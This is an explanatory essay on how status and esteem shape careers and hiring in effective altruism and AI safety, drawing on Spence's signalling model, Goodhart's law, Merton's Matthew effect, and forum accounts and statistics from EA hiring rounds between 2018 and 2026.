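# Status incentives in effective altruism and in hiring for AI safety

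## What status means in effective altruism and AI safety

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to work out which uses of time and money help others most, and then act on the answer. *Effective Altruism's Lifestyle Dilemma*, a newsletter essay by an outside commentator, emphasizes the movement's method. It says that members disagree about whether to prevent catastrophes, cure malaria or replace meat, but share a habit of weighing the options with numbers. The interest in catastrophes led many of them to AI safety, the effort to reduce risks from advanced artificial intelligence. Some people in AI safety do technical research on keeping capable systems under control, and others work on the rules that companies and governments should adopt.

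Effective altruism (EA) and AI safety overlap, but many people in AI safety have no tie to EA, and some reject the label. EA supplied much of the field's early money and staff, and newcomers to AI safety still often read EA websites, apply to organisations that EA donors support, and ask EA funders for grants. Their prospects depend a good deal on status, meaning the esteem a person has among peers and the attention, trust and opportunities that follow from it. Whether this helps or hurts depends on what people are esteemed for.

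### The forums, advisers and funders

The EA Forum, which the Centre for Effective Altruism runs, is the movement's main site for essays, announcements and arguments. LessWrong is the discussion site of the rationalists, a neighbouring community that cares about good reasoning and took an early interest in the dangers of AI. Its sister site, the Alignment Forum, restricts posting more tightly and carries research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Readers on these sites vote on posts, and the votes add up to a score called karma.

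80,000 Hours is a non-profit that gives career advice and runs a podcast and a job board. Its advice is the first account many newcomers read of which jobs matter, so it influences which jobs people admire as well as which ones they apply for.

The largest funder across both groups has long been Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Coefficient Giving (2025) reports giving more than $4 billion since 2014. The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists AI safety and the EA community among the areas it has supported, along with global health and animal welfare, so one donor's advisers have helped fund both the field and the social world around it.

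Two smaller funders matter because they back projects that are too young for a large foundation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supports work against global catastrophic risks and often lets panels of outside recommenders decide where the money goes. In one recent round, about $29 million went to AI and about $2.5 million to biosecurity. The Long-Term Future Fund did similar work for years but is now closing. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that the fund's managers were stepping back, and that donors had trusted them personally to spend the money as intended. Its parent body, EA Funds, opened a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, in August 2026. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* says the new fund will make fast, early grants and tolerate failure, betting that much more philanthropic money will soon reach the field. Giving What We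 Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* adds that Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund, another donor-backed fund in the same area, is also closing.

These bodies are closely connected. EA Funds announced in *EA Funds and CEA are merging* that it would join the Centre for Effective Altruism, so the organisation that runs the movement's main forum also houses some of its grant-makers. The Centre reports in *Building sustainable momentum* that the number of people who engaged with its programmes rose by 20 to 25% in 2025, after two years of moderate decline.

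### Why esteem counts for so much

Much of AI safety lacks quick feedback on whether the work is any good. A shop owner finds out within months whether a salesman is any good, and a charity that hands out malaria nets can run a trial and count deaths. Some AI safety work has similar feedback, since a team that tests a model for some dangerous behaviour either finds it or doesn't. But a researcher may spend years on a technique for systems that nobody has built yet, and if no catastrophe comes, nobody can say how much the technique had to do with it. A commenter on dotsam's EA Forum post *Unflattering reasons why I'm attracted to EA* pointed out that in work on man-made risks to human survival, it is often hard to judge even whether a project does good or harm.

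An employer that can't see results asks people whose judgement it trusts, so it relies on peers' opinions where a shop could use sales figures. This makes status useful to have. In a 2023 discussion on the EA Forum, Brad West described standing in the community as a way to gain access to its connections, influence and money. Under another post on the subject, *“Status” can be corrosive; here’s how I handle it*, a commenter suggested that much of what people call status could less frivolously be called funders' trust that an applicant will carry out a project competently and in line with the funders' values.

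Misjudging a candidate matters more in effective altruism and AI safety because there are few funders and employers. In a field where hundreds of firms hire independently, a candidate whom one firm misjudges can try another. Here, grant-makers and hiring managers read the same forums and ask one another for references, so one person's mistaken impression, good or bad, can spread to most of the places a candidate might apply.

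The word "status" calls for caution because it can explain almost anything after the fact. A graduate who switches from economics to AI safety may have found the arguments convincing, seen where the jobs were, or wanted the approval of friends, and the switch would look the same to an observer. It is easier to establish what a community rewards than why any one member acted, and the mechanisms described below depend only on what is rewarded.

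### Signalling

*Job Market Signaling*, by the economist Michael Spence (1973), describes an employer who cannot observe how productive an applicant will be and may not find out for some time after hiring. This makes hiring like buying a lottery ticket. Spence used "indices" for observable attributes that are fixed, such as age, and "signals" for those an applicant can change at some cost, such as education. The cost can be time or mental strain as well as money.

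His example has two groups of workers, a low group who each produce 1 unit and a high group who each produce 2. Getting $y$ units of education costs a worker $y$ in the low group and $y/2$ in the high group, and doesn't change their productivity. Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least $y^*$ of education belongs to the high group, and pays those people 2 and everyone else 1. Nobody gains by getting more than $y^*$, or by getting some education but less than $y^*$, so each worker chooses either $y^*$ or none.

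- A low-group worker stays out if $1 > 2 - y^*$, that is, if $y^*$ is above 1.
- A high-group worker buys the signal if $2 - y^*/2 > 1$, that is, if $y^*$ is below 2.

If the bar is anywhere between 1 and 2, the groups sort themselves and the employer's belief turns out to be true. In general, a signal separates strong candidates from weak ones only if the job is worth the effort of getting the signal for the strong candidates but not for the weak ones. If the signal is equally easy for everybody to get, everybody gets it and the employer learns nothing.

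Sorting workers accurately can still leave them worse off. Suppose half the workers belong to each group. Without any signal, the employer would pay everyone the average, 1.5. With the bar at $y^* = 1.5$, the low group gets 1, and the high group gets 2 but spends 0.75 on education, which leaves 1.25. The employer gets perfect information at the expense of both groups. A bar of 1.1 would have sorted them just as well, but nothing in the model lowers the bar, because any value between 1 and 2 confirms the employer's belief.

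Two other points in Spence's paper are relevant to a small field. First, a characteristic may be a good signal for one kind of job and useless for another, so ease with philosophical argument might help identify promising researchers but not people who can run an office. Second, if some kinds of applicant never enter a market, employers there never collect the evidence that would correct a wrong belief about them. Spence's numbers also leave out differences in savings. If candidates differ in savings, how hard it is for them to do, say, six months of unpaid work depends on wealth as well as ability, and the signal will partly separate rich candidates from poor ones.

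### Goodhart's law

A signal is one kind of proxy, something people measure because they can't measure what they want. Writing on monetary policy in 1975, Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes how Keith Hoskin reformulated this remark and Marilyn Strathern popularized the familiar version, that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

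Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separated four ways in which this happens.

In the *regressional* case, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting the top scorers also selects for luck. If true quality and noise vary by the same amount and both follow a bell curve, a candidate who scores two points above average is expected to be only one point better than average. Choosing by the score still beats choosing at random. The mistake is to take the score at face value or to use one that is too narrow. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the narrow score with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone.

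An *extremal* failure occurs when a relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down at the extremes, as when a wind gauge misreads gales stronger than it was designed to measure.

In the *causal* case, the person in charge interferes with whatever connected the measure to the goal. For example, a teacher who drills pupils in general test technique may raise their marks on two different tests, and a pupil's mark on one then predicts their mark on the other less well.

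*Adversarial.* Other people see the measure and act on it for their own ends. In a well-known story, which may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the reward.

Job candidates and grant applicants produce mostly the adversarial kind of Goodhart effect, though nobody has to be dishonest. A candidate who hears that employers like a certain type of project will do that type of project. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that the damage depends on the gap between the measure and the goal, especially on how often that gap is enormous. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further stops helping, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The law is more likely to hold when the gap is long-tailed, meaning that huge discrepancies are not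 that rare. Since every measure is imperfect, judging esteem as a measure of usefulness requires asking how far the two can diverge for the people at the very top of the ranking.

### The Matthew effect

Signalling and Goodhart's law concern a single decision. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert Merton studied how scientists get credit over a career. Drawing on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates and on scientists' letters, diaries and papers, he found that eminent scientists get too much credit for a given contribution and unknown scientists too little. He named the effect after the verse in Matthew's gospel about giving more to those who already have. He considered the laureates good witnesses because they were describing an injustice that had benefited them.

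Recognition also brings resources. An honoured scientist gets better facilities, does more with them, and earns further honours. A fixed number of places makes the cut-off harsher. The French Academy has 40 seats, and Merton used "the 41st chair" to describe people of equal merit who never got one, including Descartes, Molière and Proust. Some had been misjudged, but most missed out because there were no more seats. A hiring round with one opening and several excellent applicants likewise has to reject excellent people.

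The MIT Press Reader's *The Joys and Sorrows of the Matthew Effect* retells Merton's story of Lord Rayleigh, whose name had dropped off a manuscript he sent to the British Association. The committee rejected the paper as the work of a crank, then accepted it on learning who had written it. Merton thought this bias was also useful, because scientists can read only a small fraction of what their colleagues publish and a famous name at least gets an important paper noticed. By figures he cites, a single chemist read about half of one per cent of the articles in chemistry journals.

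Later research on grants has measured the effect. Applicants who land just above a funding line should be about as good as those just below it, so a wide gap between them later suggests that the award itself made a difference. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reports a comparison in which narrow winners later received more than twice as much funding as narrow losers, partly because the losers stopped applying. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, a British study, found that an early grant led to more research income later but, across the whole sample, to no other difference in academic output. Women who won did gain in citations and influence. *Early-career setback and future career impact* raises the possibility that setbacks drive out less determined people, leaving a stronger group, so an early failure may even be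 a good sign in someone who persists. All of this evidence comes from academic science. Early luck would probably matter more in AI safety, where there are fewer funders and people are earlier in their careers, but that is an inference.

### What members of the movement have said

In a Facebook comment on 6 September 2018, Kerry Vaughan, who then worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism but was giving his own view, listed three ways to be "cool in EA": keeping up with the current consensus, working on whatever is new and exciting, and having skills in some philosophical or technical area. He argued that because most people want acceptance, they take up the approved kinds of work even when their comparative advantage (the work they do best relative to what others could do) lies elsewhere. Earlier, the approved kinds had been earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate), research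 and movement building. By 2018 they included AI safety, biosecurity and lab-grown meat.

Vaughan thought the incentives discouraged people from checking the consensus for themselves, drew people into poorly understood areas with weak feedback, and left operations staff and donors with less credit than researchers. He put part of the blame on official EA advice, which had at times encouraged the pattern. The Centre's responses, he said, included a conference theme about comparative advantage, a retreat for people interested in operations, and joint work with 80,000 Hours to explain why operations jobs matter. His comment is one insider's impression and isn't backed by data, but as an employee of the movement's central organisation he had little to gain by making it up.

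Five years later, *Don't optimise for social status within the EA community* (freedomandutility, 2023) gave a similar warning, and the discussion below it drew renewed attention to Vaughan's comment. When asked for details, freedomandutility listed four ways in which esteem differs from expected impact. The largest was that a job at an EA organisation earns more esteem than an equally useful job elsewhere. The other three were that work on the long-term future earns more esteem than work on present problems, research more than operations, and philosophy more than technical research. Another member, Kaleem, was unconvinced because for each highly regarded person who fitted the list, he could think of someone about as highly regarded who fitted one item or none. He wondered how anyone could study the question properly. Freedomandutility replied that the details mattered little because people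 should assume some mismatch by default. That is reasonable advice for someone choosing a job, but it doesn't help establish how large the mismatch is.

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller disagreed in the same thread. His casual impression was that status in EA closely tracks real influence, since people who write important books, publish research and shape policy are esteemed, and he could not think of anyone doing high-impact outreach who wasn't. This is weak evidence because people whose good work went unnoticed would not come to his mind, and outreach is visible by nature. Miller conceded that changing people's minds is easier to see than reducing suffering.

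Dotsam's list of unflattering motives includes the pleasure of belonging among high-status people and elite institutions, the chance to show off at an intellectual puzzle, and a sense of moral superiority. One commenter thought most of these harmless in moderation but worried that people could come to seek esteem for its own sake and mistake the social marks of importance for importance. This is hard to notice in oneself. For example, a newcomer who admires certain researchers has a sound reason to take up their subject, because their judgement is evidence about what matters, but the newcomer would also like their approval. Both reasons lead to the same choice and feel much alike.

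### The case for status as a motive

A community probably could not do without status, and none of this shows that it should try. A commenter on dotsam's post defended status-seeking bluntly, writing, "We don't need pristine motivations." Humans evolved to seek friends, partners and rank through moral behaviour. It is good if that drive can serve people in need, and a movement that shames its members for having it will lose members and help fewer people. Every community honours something, and one that honours useful work gives ambitious people a better goal than one that honours wealth.

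Esteem also takes little money or effort to give. Another commenter on dotsam's post remarked that EAs who took large pay cuts might be trading money for status. The remark was somewhat cynical, but such a trade greatly helps a non-profit that competes with technology companies for staff. A commenter on the post about corrosive status observed that some people in EA feel underappreciated, and that it takes almost no effort to thank somebody for working on a problem, even before criticising the work.

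The argument is strong for appreciation and weaker for rank. Everyone can be thanked, but only a few people can be the most admired researchers in a field, and the rest lose time to the contest and worry about it. Measuring people by the good they do also gives each of them a motive to overrate their own kind of work. The main difficulty, which the defenders partly share, is whether esteem goes to useful work, as they assume. The dispute depends more on how well esteem tracks useful work than on motives. If it tracks it well, impure motives are no great problem. But if esteem goes to work that merely looks useful, a newcomer who takes the community's admiration as a guide will be misled even if their motives are pure.

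### Four questions to ask of any reward

That can be checked, at least roughly, by asking the same questions about each reward. What do employers, funders or readers reward, and what quality does it stand in for? How far do the two differ, and what is the evidence? Who is harmed by the difference: the candidate who spends months on a signal, the employer who overlooks a better candidate, or the people the work should protect?

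Vaughan answers most of these questions in his comment. He wrote that the community used work on fashionable problems as a proxy for usefulness and rewarded it accordingly, which hurt people whose talents lay elsewhere and the causes that could have used them. He had only his impression of how far fashionable research differed from useful research.

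## The 2018–19 hiring rounds and the scarcity of jobs

Hiring provides firmer evidence than Vaughan's impressions, because applicants and employers can count applications, hours and offers. In early 2019, a pseudonymous EA Forum member published *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, which listed 20 positions they had applied for over twelve months, the stage each application reached and the hours it took. None led to an offer. The applicant had ranked 16th among roughly 6,000 German medical students and had eight peer-reviewed publications, so a weak CV does not easily explain the result. One commenter believed the post was already the most upvoted in the Forum's history.

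### Twenty applications

Every position was in long-term future work, movement building or "meta" work such as grant-making, which supports other people's projects. The applicant warned that jobs in global health or animal welfare might be different. Eight of the 20 applications took most of the time spent applying.

| Position | How far the application went | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Research Scholars Programme, Future of Humanity Institute (Oxford) | Out after the second work test | 50 |
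| Early-career biosecurity grant, Open Philanthropy | No grant after a single stage | 40 |
| Chief of staff to the philosopher Will MacAskill | No offer after a two-day work trial | 32 |
| Head of research operations, Global Priorities Institute (Oxford) | No offer after an in-person trial, the last of four stages | 32 |
| Research analyst, Open Philanthropy | Out after a work test | 22 |
| Researcher, Effective Giving UK | No offer after what seemed to be the final interview | 15 |
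| Two project managers, Future of Humanity Institute (one for its AI governance group) | No offer after the final interview | 10 each |

A work test is a sample task that resembles the job. The other twelve applications took 87 hours, and the applicant abandoned three of them, one because of visa problems. All 20 applications took 298 hours, or about seven and a half working weeks. The applicant estimated that including the time spent finding and choosing openings would roughly double that total. Only four of the 20 processes were paid.

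An early rejection often means a poor fit, but this applicant reached the last stage, or what seemed to be the last stage, for five jobs. Employers who gave feedback at that point usually said that the application had met their standard but somebody else was better. The sociologist Robert Merton called this position the "41st chair", after the French Academy, which has only 40 seats and so leaves out some qualified people.

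For years the movement's advisers had instead said that EA was short of talent. *A naive analysis on if EA is Talent constrained* (2020) lists several examples. In 2015, 80,000 Hours urged readers to focus on talent gaps rather than funding gaps. In 2017 it wrote that the world desperately needed AI strategists, and in 2018 it called operations management the biggest bottleneck in EA. As late as 2019, EA organisations rated their lack of talent at 3 out of 5 and their lack of money at 1.

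The applicant had read most of 80,000 Hours' advice, attended several conferences and consulted dozens of people, and thought a job would be easy to get. More than one person seriously suggested applying for the top operations post at Open Philanthropy, which went to the former chief operating officer of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. The applicant at first took personalised invitations to apply as a sign of being halfway to getting the job, and a friend described one as "really close" to an offer. In the comments, a staff member at 80,000 Hours accepted part of the blame. He wrote that the phrase "talent gap" had misled people, because most of the problems his organisation cared about lacked people with very specific skills, not talented people in general.

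Bad information only partly explains the applicant's 20 applications. The applicant did not think most EA jobs were clearly better than biosecurity work elsewhere or a master's degree in machine learning. But a job at a major EA organisation felt like having made it, while the alternatives felt like more preparation. EA vacancies also arrived by email, whereas finding and judging biosecurity jobs took research.

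A commenter suggested another reason, which is that nearly all advisers approve of a job at a well-known EA organisation while each alternative has its doubters, so the EA job looks safest even if it does no more good. The applicant had asked ten knowledgeable people to rank the options, and their answers support this only in part. Six put the Open Philanthropy research job first, but the ten otherwise split almost evenly between management at an EA organisation, biosecurity and machine learning.

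### The hours other applicants spent

One reader pointed out that the person who writes such a post is likely to be an outlier. Others responded with their own figures for 2018. One, who won a place on the Research Scholars Programme, had spent at least 220 hours on changing career, including about 101 on particular applications. This commenter could afford it because they had more than $10,000 in savings and could move back in with their parents. Another, who took a job at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), had spent about 70 hours on interviews and tests, plus a 60-hour trial, and earned about $3,000 for the work. That commenter thought they had been treated fairly, and noted that the only employer they applied to outside EA, the news site Vox, had asked for the most unpaid work. A recent graduate of a leading university had made more than 20 failed applications in seven months, and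 their depression and anxiety had worsened.

Most applicants lose far less time. Charity Science, a small EA employer, estimated that it rejected half of its applicants after they had spent about three hours applying, and that it hired 2.5% of all applicants. The people who lose the most time do well enough to keep advancing but not well enough to be hired, and they are the people a movement short of talent would least want to exhaust.

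Some of the hours came from how employers set their tests. Open Philanthropy told applicants for one test that past candidates had spent two to eight hours on it, but gave no limit. The applicant spent 16 hours, and three acquaintances spent 8, 16 and 24. They all knew that the competition was strong and that more time would improve the result, so they had a reason to add hours. Workers in Spence's model overspend on education for much the same reason. Open Philanthropy called the missing limit an oversight and added one. The applicant replied that an unenforced limit rewards people who ignore it, and had once skipped a job for that reason. Software that times the test would enforce the limit for tasks short enough to finish in one sitting.

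### Inside Open Philanthropy's 2018 round

The research-analyst application on the list belonged to a round that Open Philanthropy opened in February 2018. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the round, described it from the employer's side in *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* (2019). Candidates went through a CV screen, three paid work tests done from home, an interview and a three-month paid trial. Another applicant put the number of applicants at "many hundreds". More than a hundred had very strong CVs and seemed committed to the mission. Open Philanthropy invited 17 people to the trial, and 12 took part. It hired four of them, plus a fifth person whose work tests were so good that no trial was necessary. At most one in twenty of the applicants with very strong CVs got a job.

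Muehlhauser said the bottleneck was in his own organisation. Much of the work was new, so staff had few training materials and no finished examples to show people. They usually could not tell who would suit the job until about two months into the trial. In a comment on the applicant's post, he added that the process probably turned away many people who would have done well. A high score on the third test was informative, but a middling or low score often left staff with no idea whether the person was a good fit. Letting more suitable applicants through would have meant also letting through many more unsuitable ones.

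He suspected that one test, a simulated grant evaluation, gave too much credit to people who already knew certain ideas. Whether candidates know such ideas depends partly on whom they talk to, so the test may have measured social access as well as ability.

Contacts also affected who applied. Of the 58 people who did best on the tests, 90% had heard of the job through several sources in Open Philanthropy's existing networks, and none came from cold outreach. Muehlhauser gave no comparable figure for all applicants, so the 90% is not evidence that people with connections were better candidates. More tellingly, he reported that three of the five people hired might plausibly not have applied without encouragement from staff. An equally good candidate whom nobody at Open Philanthropy knew would have had to apply without that encouragement.

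Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, reported in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* that the organization was hiring research analysts again, but without advertising the posts publicly, and would probably try out far fewer people. This spared outsiders a long process that most of them would have failed, but it also excluded some who might have passed.

Nationality also mattered, since about 40% of applicants, and 30% of the 58 best performers, needed a visa to work in the United States. Denise Melchin's *My mistakes on the path to impact* describes how this could end a candidacy. After two unpaid internships at EA organisations, she applied for about seven research and grant-making roles in 2018, reached the last stage four times and received no job offers. Open Philanthropy offered her a three-month trial but then found that it could not provide a visa.

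Employers found hiring hard for social reasons too. A commenter on the applicant's post had made about 20 hires in other fields, spending 20 to 40 hours on each, but needed eight months and hundreds of hours to fill a first EA role. One fear was that a dismissed employee's story could damage the employer's reputation in a community where everybody knows everybody. Both offers went to people whom the manager had favoured in notes from early on, so the extra caution achieved little here.

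### Why people queue

Milan Griffes, who had worked at GiveWell, argued in *EA jobs provide scarce non-monetary goods* (2019) that cutting pay, a standard economic response to too many applicants, would not work for EA jobs because salary is only part of what they provide. They also bring status among other EAs, a sense of purpose, the reassurance of doing nearly as much good as possible, and membership of a group the employee admires. Griffes had been surprised by how differently people treated him once they learned that he worked at GiveWell, even though his job was entry-level.

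Suppose a job pays $60,000, the candidate could earn $90,000 elsewhere, and the candidate values the job's purpose, colleagues and esteem at $50,000. The job is worth $110,000 to the candidate, so the employer could cut the salary by almost $20,000 without losing them. In general, someone applies when $w + s > u$, where $w$ is the wage, $s$ is the value of everything else about the job and $u$ is the value of the best alternative. A deep enough cut would still shorten the queue of applicants, but the first to leave would be those with good outside offers, those with families to support and those who care little about standing in the community, all of whom an employer might well want to keep.

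Griffes called his argument a hypothesis, and members disagreed about how much esteem these jobs carry. One commenter on the applicant's post said they knew very few EAs who would rank earning to give below other work in "coolness". Another said they had often seen people dismiss offers to donate $10,000 a year and tell the donor to do direct work instead.

Many applicants can be left without work because they are queuing for esteemed jobs, or because few of them have the rare skills employers need. Open Philanthropy's account adds a third possibility, that employers cannot judge or train the good people who apply. These explanations lead to different predictions.

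| Explanation | Pay | Vacancies | Applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| People want the esteem and purpose | Employers can pay less than rivals and still hire | Fill easily | Many, including many who could do the job |
| A skill is rare | Employers must offer more, and may still fail | Stay open or reappear | Few who meet the bar, however many apply |
| Employers can't judge or train people | Higher pay adds few hires | Few, because managers lack time | Many strong candidates, whom employers cannot tell apart |

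The 2018 round fits a combination of esteem and limited capacity. It drew many strong applicants, and the employer could not tell which would succeed. Hiring for technical AI safety looks more like a skill shortage. In a later round, an Open Philanthropy employee reported that the organization's technical safety roles had drawn a total of only 53 applicants so far, about half as many as its governance roles, and that it could not match the salaries at AI companies. The employee added that in earlier rounds the team would often have hired nobody if the top one to three candidates had been unavailable.

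This is good evidence that employers believe quality drops steeply below their first choices, but weaker evidence that it actually does. An employer that hires only its top three candidates never learns how the fourth would have done, and Muehlhauser's admission about wrongly rejected candidates is a reason to think the fourth might have done well.

### Acceptance rates

CEA later published figures for 12 vacancies between January 2021 and April 2022. Seven were full recruitment rounds, and five were "expressions of interest", standing invitations to apply for roles that CEA might fill later. Both kinds drew just over 50 applications per role. CEA first reported hiring 2.4% of applicants in the full rounds.

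A commenter calculated a success rate of 1.85%, lower than CEA's 2.4%, by dividing seven hires by about 378 applications (seven rounds with about 54 applicants each). CEA had left out a round in which it hired nobody, so its figure was the chance of being hired in a round that led to a hire. It agreed that 1.85% was more useful for judging how hard it is to be hired. Including expressions of interest, which led to no hires, would lower the rate to 1.1%, though CEA objected that it was not actively recruiting for those roles.

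The average success rate also depends on how it is calculated. Suppose one role has 100 applicants, another has 10, and each leads to one hire. The average of the two success rates, 1% and 10%, is 5.5%, but only two of the 110 applicants (1.8%) got a job. CEA used the second method, and its critic agreed, because most applicants are in the crowded rounds.

CEA compared its search for a product manager with data on similar jobs at fast-growing technology companies from Ashby, a recruiting platform.

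| Measure | CEA | Technology companies |
|---|---|---|
| Hires per applicant | 2% | 4% |
| Offers per applicant | 2% | about 8% |
| Hires per candidate at a late interview | 1 in 7 | 1 in 5 |
| Offers per candidate at a late interview | 1 in 7 | 2 in 5 |

CEA thought it was perhaps slightly more selective than these companies. Its critic thought the gap was large and argued for counting offers, since a person who turns down an offer could have had the job. The critic has the better case on the arithmetic, but a CEA staff member gave good reasons not to treat acceptance rates as a measure of quality. No finalist for the post had ever held the title of product manager. When CEA later advertised a similar job and some job boards outside EA picked it up, applications rose from 52 to 113, although the hiring standard had not changed.

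Candidates accepted every offer CEA made in its full rounds, while those in the technology data turned down about half of theirs. One would expect this if Griffes is right, because people who value a job for its purpose and community are less likely to have an equally attractive alternative. But CEA made only seven offers, so the evidence is no more than suggestive.

CEA's process was also much shorter than those of 2018. CEA estimated that people who passed the initial screening in its full rounds spent an average of 1.9 hours on the later stages.

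### Degrees and connections

Many rejected applicants believe they were turned down because they lacked the right university or the right friends. A job seeker who had applied unsuccessfully for 17 EA roles surveyed others in August and September 2023, through EA chat groups, a careers service and a LinkedIn group. She received 91 replies and interviewed 19 of the respondents for 15 minutes each, then sorted her notes into themes without a prior hypothesis. Of the 84 people who described their feelings about the search, 75 expressed negative ones. Interviewees called hiring a "black box" because employers listed the stages but did not explain how they chose between people. Several blamed their lack of a degree from a university like Harvard or Oxford, and some thought contacts counted for more than test results.

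These are the perceptions of people still looking for work. Anyone who had found a job quickly was unlikely to answer, and the researcher did not interview employers. She also chose not to collect demographic data, and later called this a mistake because it kept her from comparing groups.

Karnofsky wrote in *Hi, I'm Holden Karnofsky. AMA about jobs at Open Philanthropy* that his organisation usually paid more attention to work tests than to CVs. In its 2018 round, markers graded the tests without knowing who had written them. Muehlhauser, who had dropped out of the University of Minnesota and worked in a computer repair shop, thought EA employers cared less about credentials than most elite employers did. But Open Philanthropy's round began with a CV screen, where having a famous university on a CV could help an applicant.

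The applicant's post shows that an excellent record doesn't guarantee a job. The applicant knew several people who were in the top 5% of their course, at a university like Oxford or in a subject like medicine, and had made five or more applications without success. None of these accounts can show whether an elite degree raises the odds. An employer could have many Oxford graduates on staff because it prefers them or because many of them apply. Employers could find out by comparing how often candidates from different universities pass the CV screen, and how often those with similar test results get offers.

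Class may matter in ways a CV doesn't show. One commenter, who described an ordinary background and top test scores, had been severely depressed for a year and a half while trying to enter the field. The commenter wrote that some employers didn't realise a two-week trial could force someone to quit a job, and that people from elite backgrounds expected enthusiasm and gratitude that others found unnatural. The remark about enthusiasm surprised Muehlhauser, because his colleagues tended to respond to exciting news with doubt. He agreed about money and said it was a major reason for paying candidates. Paying for tests and trials removes part of the advantage of wealth, which Spence's model leaves out, but it doesn't help someone who can't leave a job for three months.

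### The market in 2025 and 2026

Forum members were still linking to *After one year of applying for EA jobs* in May 2026, one of them in a post titled *Why I won't wait for my dream EA role*. By 2025, applicant numbers had become harder to interpret. In one discussion that year, members mentioned an Open Philanthropy job with more than 1,200 applicants. A commenter with hiring experience insisted that over 800 must have been automated or careless applications with no chance. That would still leave up to 400 people for one job, but it would make the total a poor guide to a serious candidate's chances.

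Competition was also uneven, and was fiercest for jobs at a few well-known employers. An 80,000 Hours employee, answering a similar complaint, recalled about 500 applications for a recent adviser post there. But the organisation's job board listed 715 jobs at the time, and the employee estimated that 5,000 to 10,000 people considered themselves EAs, too few to submit hundreds of applications for every job.

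A recruiter in animal advocacy argued in the 2025 discussion that skill shortages and frustrated applicants can exist together. Her organisation had advertised about 3,000 jobs between 2021 and 2024. Employers re-advertised 18% of the roughly 380 jobs it classed as high-impact, and 2.5% of the rest. A skill shortage would lead to repeated advertising. However, her definition of high-impact jobs included those that needed scarce skills, which accounts for some of the difference. The market for AI safety staff may also differ from the one in animal advocacy.

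The applicant debating the recruiter wanted employers to skip open rounds and hire good people they already knew. The recruiter replied that a bad hire costs three to five times as much as a hiring round, and that relying on contacts makes a bad hire more likely. On her figures, hiring through contacts would save money unless it raised the chance of a bad hire by at least 20 to 33 percentage points. Neither had data on how much it raises that chance. The calculation also leaves out the work a better candidate would have done and the loss to people who never hear about the job. Another hiring manager argued that open rounds are fairer, because people build networks partly on merit and partly on a liking for people similar to themselves.

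## The advice to publish your work

Applicants unknown to employers can try to become known by publishing their work. In 2025 Conor Barnes and Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours asked 38 people who run AI safety organisations whom they wanted to hire and how newcomers could prepare. The respondents "strongly emphasised" being public with one's work (Barnes 2025, *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*). The advice was to show projects, write posts and comments, make videos, and build useful things and share them. Employers need to know that a candidate can do the work and is proactive, energetic and reasonable, and Barnes thought public work was one of the best ways to show this.

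The survey records what leaders say they want, which may differ from what swayed them in their last hiring round. Barnes also did not say how many of the 38 raised the point. He lists the people employers find hardest to hire as chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know about AI, and a blog is a poor way to prove most of these qualifications.

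A 2023 account supports the advice better because its writer had been on both sides of hiring. He applied for several AI safety jobs in 2022, during a PhD in machine learning. He expected to find one easily because people kept saying that the field needed researchers, but employers turned him down. He later started Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, and ran its hiring rounds. He asked readers to imagine two applicants for a research job with similar training and equally good ideas, one of whom has also spent three months on a relevant project and published the code. An employer can use that project to judge the applicant's skill, see that they finish things, and infer that they liked the work enough to want more of it. He called this legible evidence, meaning evidence that an outsider can check quickly. Several organisations had approached him because of his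 public posts.

He also thought hiring in the field was fairly meritocratic, for two reasons. In the 70 to 100 interviews he ran that year, he could soon find the limits of a candidate's expertise with a well-chosen question. And when he learned who had got the jobs he wanted, they seemed to him a better fit. The second reason is weaker, because he was one of the rejected candidates himself and turned out to be able enough to found a research organisation. A mentor who selects applicants for a research programme replied that screening CVs is very noisy and favours people whose skills are easy to see. This mentor sets applicants a ten-hour task and accepts many who look mediocre on paper.

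An employer that can't verify anyone's ability may hire nobody, so a candidate who makes their skill visible can fill a job that would otherwise stay empty. A commenter on an 80,000 Hours adviser's essay once thought that becoming known helped one candidate only at another's expense, but later changed their mind.

### When more applicants publish

The newsletter that carried the findings, 80,000 Hours' *Survey results*, has more than 500,000 subscribers. Advice to publish that reaches so many people can make published work a weaker signal.

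In a hypothetical pool of 100 applicants, 20 are strong. At first, 60% of the strong applicants and 15% of the others publish something. That is 12 strong applicants and 12 others, so 50% of those who publish are strong, compared with 20% of the whole pool. After the advice to publish spreads, 80% of the strong applicants and 50% of the others publish. That is 16 strong applicants and 40 others, so only 29% of those who publish are strong.

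The rise in publishing does not cause the drop by itself. What matters is the ratio between the two rates:

$$\frac{\text{strong publishers}}{\text{other publishers}} = \frac{20}{80} \times \frac{\text{rate among the strong}}{\text{rate among the rest}}$$

The ratio of strong applicants' publishing rate to weaker applicants' falls from 4 (60/15) to 1.6 (80/50). If the weaker applicants' rate had risen only from 15% to 20%, the ratio would have stayed at 4, and half of the publishers would still be strong. The signal weakens because the weaker applicants respond more to the advice.

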